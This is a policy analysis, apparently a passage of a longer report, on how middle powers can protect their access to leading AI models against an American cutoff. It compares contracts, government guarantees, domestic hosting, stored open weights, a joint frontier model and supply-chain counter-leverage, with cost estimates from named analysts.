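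Such guarantees take months or years to negotiate, and a later president may abandon them, as happened to Iran's airlines in 2018. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht writes that a technology deal between Britain and the United States points in exactly the right direction but has stalled. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to abandon, but it would also be more difficult to obtain.

A country can try to give its supplier reasons to keep a guarantee of access. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests hosting secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, buying large stakes in those companies, and supporting American foreign policy. A supplier state would want that last concession anyway. Forethought also recommends adopting AI widely, so that developers would lose more by cutting the country off. But the country would also lose more from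 a cutoff, and by Hirschman's reasoning the side with less to lose has the influence.

### Running models at home

Hosting a model domestically is the best protection against a sudden shutdown. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A government would need many such groups, because each can answer only a limited number of requests at once. With $100 million it could buy roughly 30 to 50 groups, before paying for staff and electricity. A government that already had a suitable data centre could probably set them up within months.

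Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different supplier states, keep an open-weight model on domestic machines as a fallback, and practise switching to it. A withdrawal like the one in June would then make services worse without stopping them. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly told the country's own national security agencies to draw on diverse suppliers and keep control of their systems.

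A hosted model still becomes outdated if nobody supplies a newer one, and the chips it runs on usually come from an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security finding that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and that in four out of five of those cases the partner is American. National data centres therefore tend to replace dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on American hardware. If the United States stopped chip sales, existing machines would keep running, but a dependent country could not easily replace them or add more.

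### The politics of open weights

Storing downloaded weights costs very little, but a state still depends on the model's maker for the next generation. For the best open models, it also depends on the Chinese government, whose draft export rules would give officials a way to refuse their release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might restrict future releases if, for example, attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Leicht doubts that China would keep publishing its best models once other countries relied on them.

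Washington could also close off this option. If it persuaded its allies to avoid Chinese models, it would have influence over both their main supplier and their fallback. In July, the Little Tech Association, which represents technology start-ups, proposed a distinction that could help these allies. The association would accept stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction operates or controls, but not for published weights that someone runs domestically without a foreign connection. An ally could write the same distinction into its purchasing rules before a dispute began.

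Governments need to save the weights of each good model when it comes out, and they need people who can test and adapt it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that a programme to test models and train specialists costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

### Building a leading model

A country that could train its own leading models would no longer need anyone's permission to use the newest version. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) estimates what this would cost a group of allied democracies over four years.

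| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Winning public support, including electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the power grid | 13 |
| Access to American coding agents | 3 |
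| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres may be off by a lot, though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude. He expects the project to take about two years from launch to deploy a leading model. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees.

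The total comes to about $125 billion a year. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, forecasts that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone. The project could manage with less because it would not have to serve billions of users at first. But it would need American chips throughout and American coding agents at the beginning, so Washington could stop it with the same kind of denial it is meant to escape.

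No group of governments has started anything on this scale. European governments announced their closest attempt, EFAI, on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory backed by seven countries. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

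That is roughly a four-hundredth of Leicht's budget, but EFAI has a different purpose. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the planners wanted to fill a gap in research that is not yet ready for the market, and to help researchers start companies. EFAI may produce valuable ideas, but a ministry that lost access to Claude in 2027 could not expect it to provide a replacement.

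The EU is also subsidising computing power. On 30 July it opened a call for seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Brookings reports that the EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The first sites should open around mid-2028. If each had 100,000 chips, as earlier EU plans proposed, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips Leicht thinks one competitive project needs.

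Two smaller programmes pay for models more directly. One is a competition to train a large European model, which the European Commission launched in February (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). It has since chosen a consortium called EUROPA, which will build a model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many, although size is only a rough guide to ability. EUROPA's model is to be open, so European governments could keep it, and Beijing and Washington would have less say over its successor.

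Germany has put €125 million into a contest for new AI laboratories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND, the German innovation agency that runs the contest, offers up to ten teams as much as €25 million each, according to its *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* After two years, up to three remaining teams will get help to raise up to €1 billion each.

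In June, Britain announced £1.1 billion for its chip industry and a strategy for domestic computing power (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). The money includes £750 million for a national supercomputer planned for 2030. The same day, the London company Cosine said that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others would help it build a British model, Lumen Sovereign, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol (Constantin, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski describe what appears to be the same project as an open-weight model due in late 2026. In October, the government promised further help for British AI companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

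Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a leading training cluster needs 130 to 180. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is paying for the ability to run, test and adapt models, and that the government does not claim in its official plans to match the leaders. Britain remains exposed to an American refusal, and they think the remedy is mainly diplomatic.

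Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, while each builds its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is already developing models for robots, though it will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips and its first major model is not expected until around fiscal year 2028.

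Governments could support such a project as customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Half a per cent of that, spent on European AI, would equal the public contribution to the gigafactories.

Washington may object even to this limited cooperation. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 countries that had signed the American-led declaration on AI. The draft says that membership of a related American supply-chain agreement is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new AI organisation led by China, but the wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

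### What dependent states could withhold in return

Some dependent states make things that American AI companies need, and Leicht's project relies on this. If Washington stopped selling it chips, its members would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield". He hopes Nvidia, which needs these supplies and likes having many customers, would then lobby the US government to keep selling. The members would be asking only for trade to continue, a much smaller demand than a change in American industrial policy.

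How soon such a threat would cause harm depends on the product. A chip factory that fails to get a new EUV machine still has its old ones, so American AI developers might notice little for a year or more. Every new AI processor needs memory chips, so a stoppage would hurt as soon as stocks ran out, much as China's rare earth restrictions did in 2025. South Korea could therefore cause harm sooner than the Netherlands, although ASML's machines would be harder to replace.

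The Netherlands is also not entirely free to decide. American export rules already reach some foreign chipmaking equipment that uses American technology, and a Dutch refusal to sell would hurt TSMC and other customers in friendly countries first. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips but depends on American weapons and support against China, so a threat to stop supplying Nvidia would be hard to believe.

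The Gulf states can offer money, energy and land. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and Chatham House judges that it used its wealth and energy to negotiate privileged access to American models. The UAE could obstruct American companies that run services from its new data centres, but this would leave its investment idle, and the companies could move much of the work elsewhere. Such assets probably help a country more when it is negotiating access than after losing it.

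Brookings opposes using supply chains to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation that dependent states want to avoid. Leicht acknowledges much of this danger, and told Reed that the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by reducing intelligence cooperation, including over Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy would solve this. A country that uses its chip supplies to protect a joint project also cannot trade them for better access to American models. Chatham House suggests making that trade openly by offering specialised supplies to leading AI companies in return for guaranteed long-term access.

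| Defence | Cost | Time needed | Protects the current model? | Secures the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Low | Until the next purchase | Against the company, but not its government | Only against informal pressure |
| Government guarantee | Concessions or investment | Months or years | While the supplier state keeps its word | Only if it limits delays |
| Domestic hosting | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months, or longer without a data centre | Yes | No |
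| Stored open weights | Very low, plus hosting | Days | Yes | Only if the maker publishes it |
| Joint leading model | About $500 billion | About two years from launch | Yes | Yes, if it keeps up |
| Counter-leverage | Risk of retaliation | Little, for the few states that have it | By deterrence | By deterrence |

### Whether to build or import

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete to make the best use of imported leading models. They think these countries have no prospect of winning the race to develop such models, but do have capable governments and industries that AI could improve a great deal. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI.

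Leicht objects to national models partly because they fail slowly. A government that has spent several hundred million on one can always wait another year for results, and may meanwhile push firms and agencies to use an inferior product. As an example of such a product, he jokes about French officials struggling to log in to a domestic video service. He would rather governments negotiate national agreements with several developers, keep secure domestic systems for defence, and perhaps maintain a company such as France's Mistral as a shared European fallback.

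He distinguishes three dangers for importers. A supplier may raise prices or stop offering its full-strength model, it may ration supply when chips are scarce, or it may cut the customer off. He considers the first danger, which includes losing the full-strength model, the mildest, and proposes competition between suppliers as the remedy. Competition works against one difficult company, but not against an order from Washington that covers them all. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of Leicht and Ball's paper lists durable guarantees of access among the open questions, and the case for importing depends heavily on the answer.

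European developers argue that Europe should build its own models. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, warned in October that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on leading models, and the head of the German translation company DeepL said "We need our own models" (Constantin (2026), *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Both companies would benefit from public support. An EU envoy said in November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews (2026), *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*), which would leave little time for data centres that open in 2028 to help.

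Leicht himself makes the most rigorous argument for building. If the newest models bring decisive economic and military advantages and Washington cannot be trusted to share them, every import agreement is a gamble and only a country's own leading model is safe. He thinks the evidence for both conditions is growing, but he still prefers importing for now because he does not believe cautious finance ministries will risk $500 billion on a speculative project.

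He argues against a compromise in which Europe builds models that stay a few months behind. If Washington withholds the best models, he says, followers will be unable to study them, and having the second-best models will not help. If Washington keeps selling access, importing is cheaper. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, he adds that Americans would dislike an open-weight follower because it would spread dangerous abilities and leave their companies only about four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

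This argument leaves out update denial, in which Washington would sell a model widely but make some countries wait. Followers could then still study the model, and a country forced to wait could use theirs instead. Leicht grants that followers weaken American leverage "a bit". If Clayton and colleagues are right about how much difference a modest alternative makes, he is probably underestimating the value of a second-best European model, at least for work that does not need the newest model.

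Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy rather than a choice between building and importing models. It combines negotiated access to leading models with domestic hosting, stored open weights, shared regional projects and specialist training. They also want governments to keep paying for ordinary security work, such as installing fixes and managing passwords, because a pound spent there almost certainly protects a poorer country more than a pound spent training a model.

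Their strategy would let a tax office or a hospital keep working through a long dispute. They acknowledge that a trailing model gives a country "a floor, not parity", and the strategy protects cyber defenders less well. Until a group of allies can build a leading model, defenders' access to the newest models will depend on an agreement with the supplier state.
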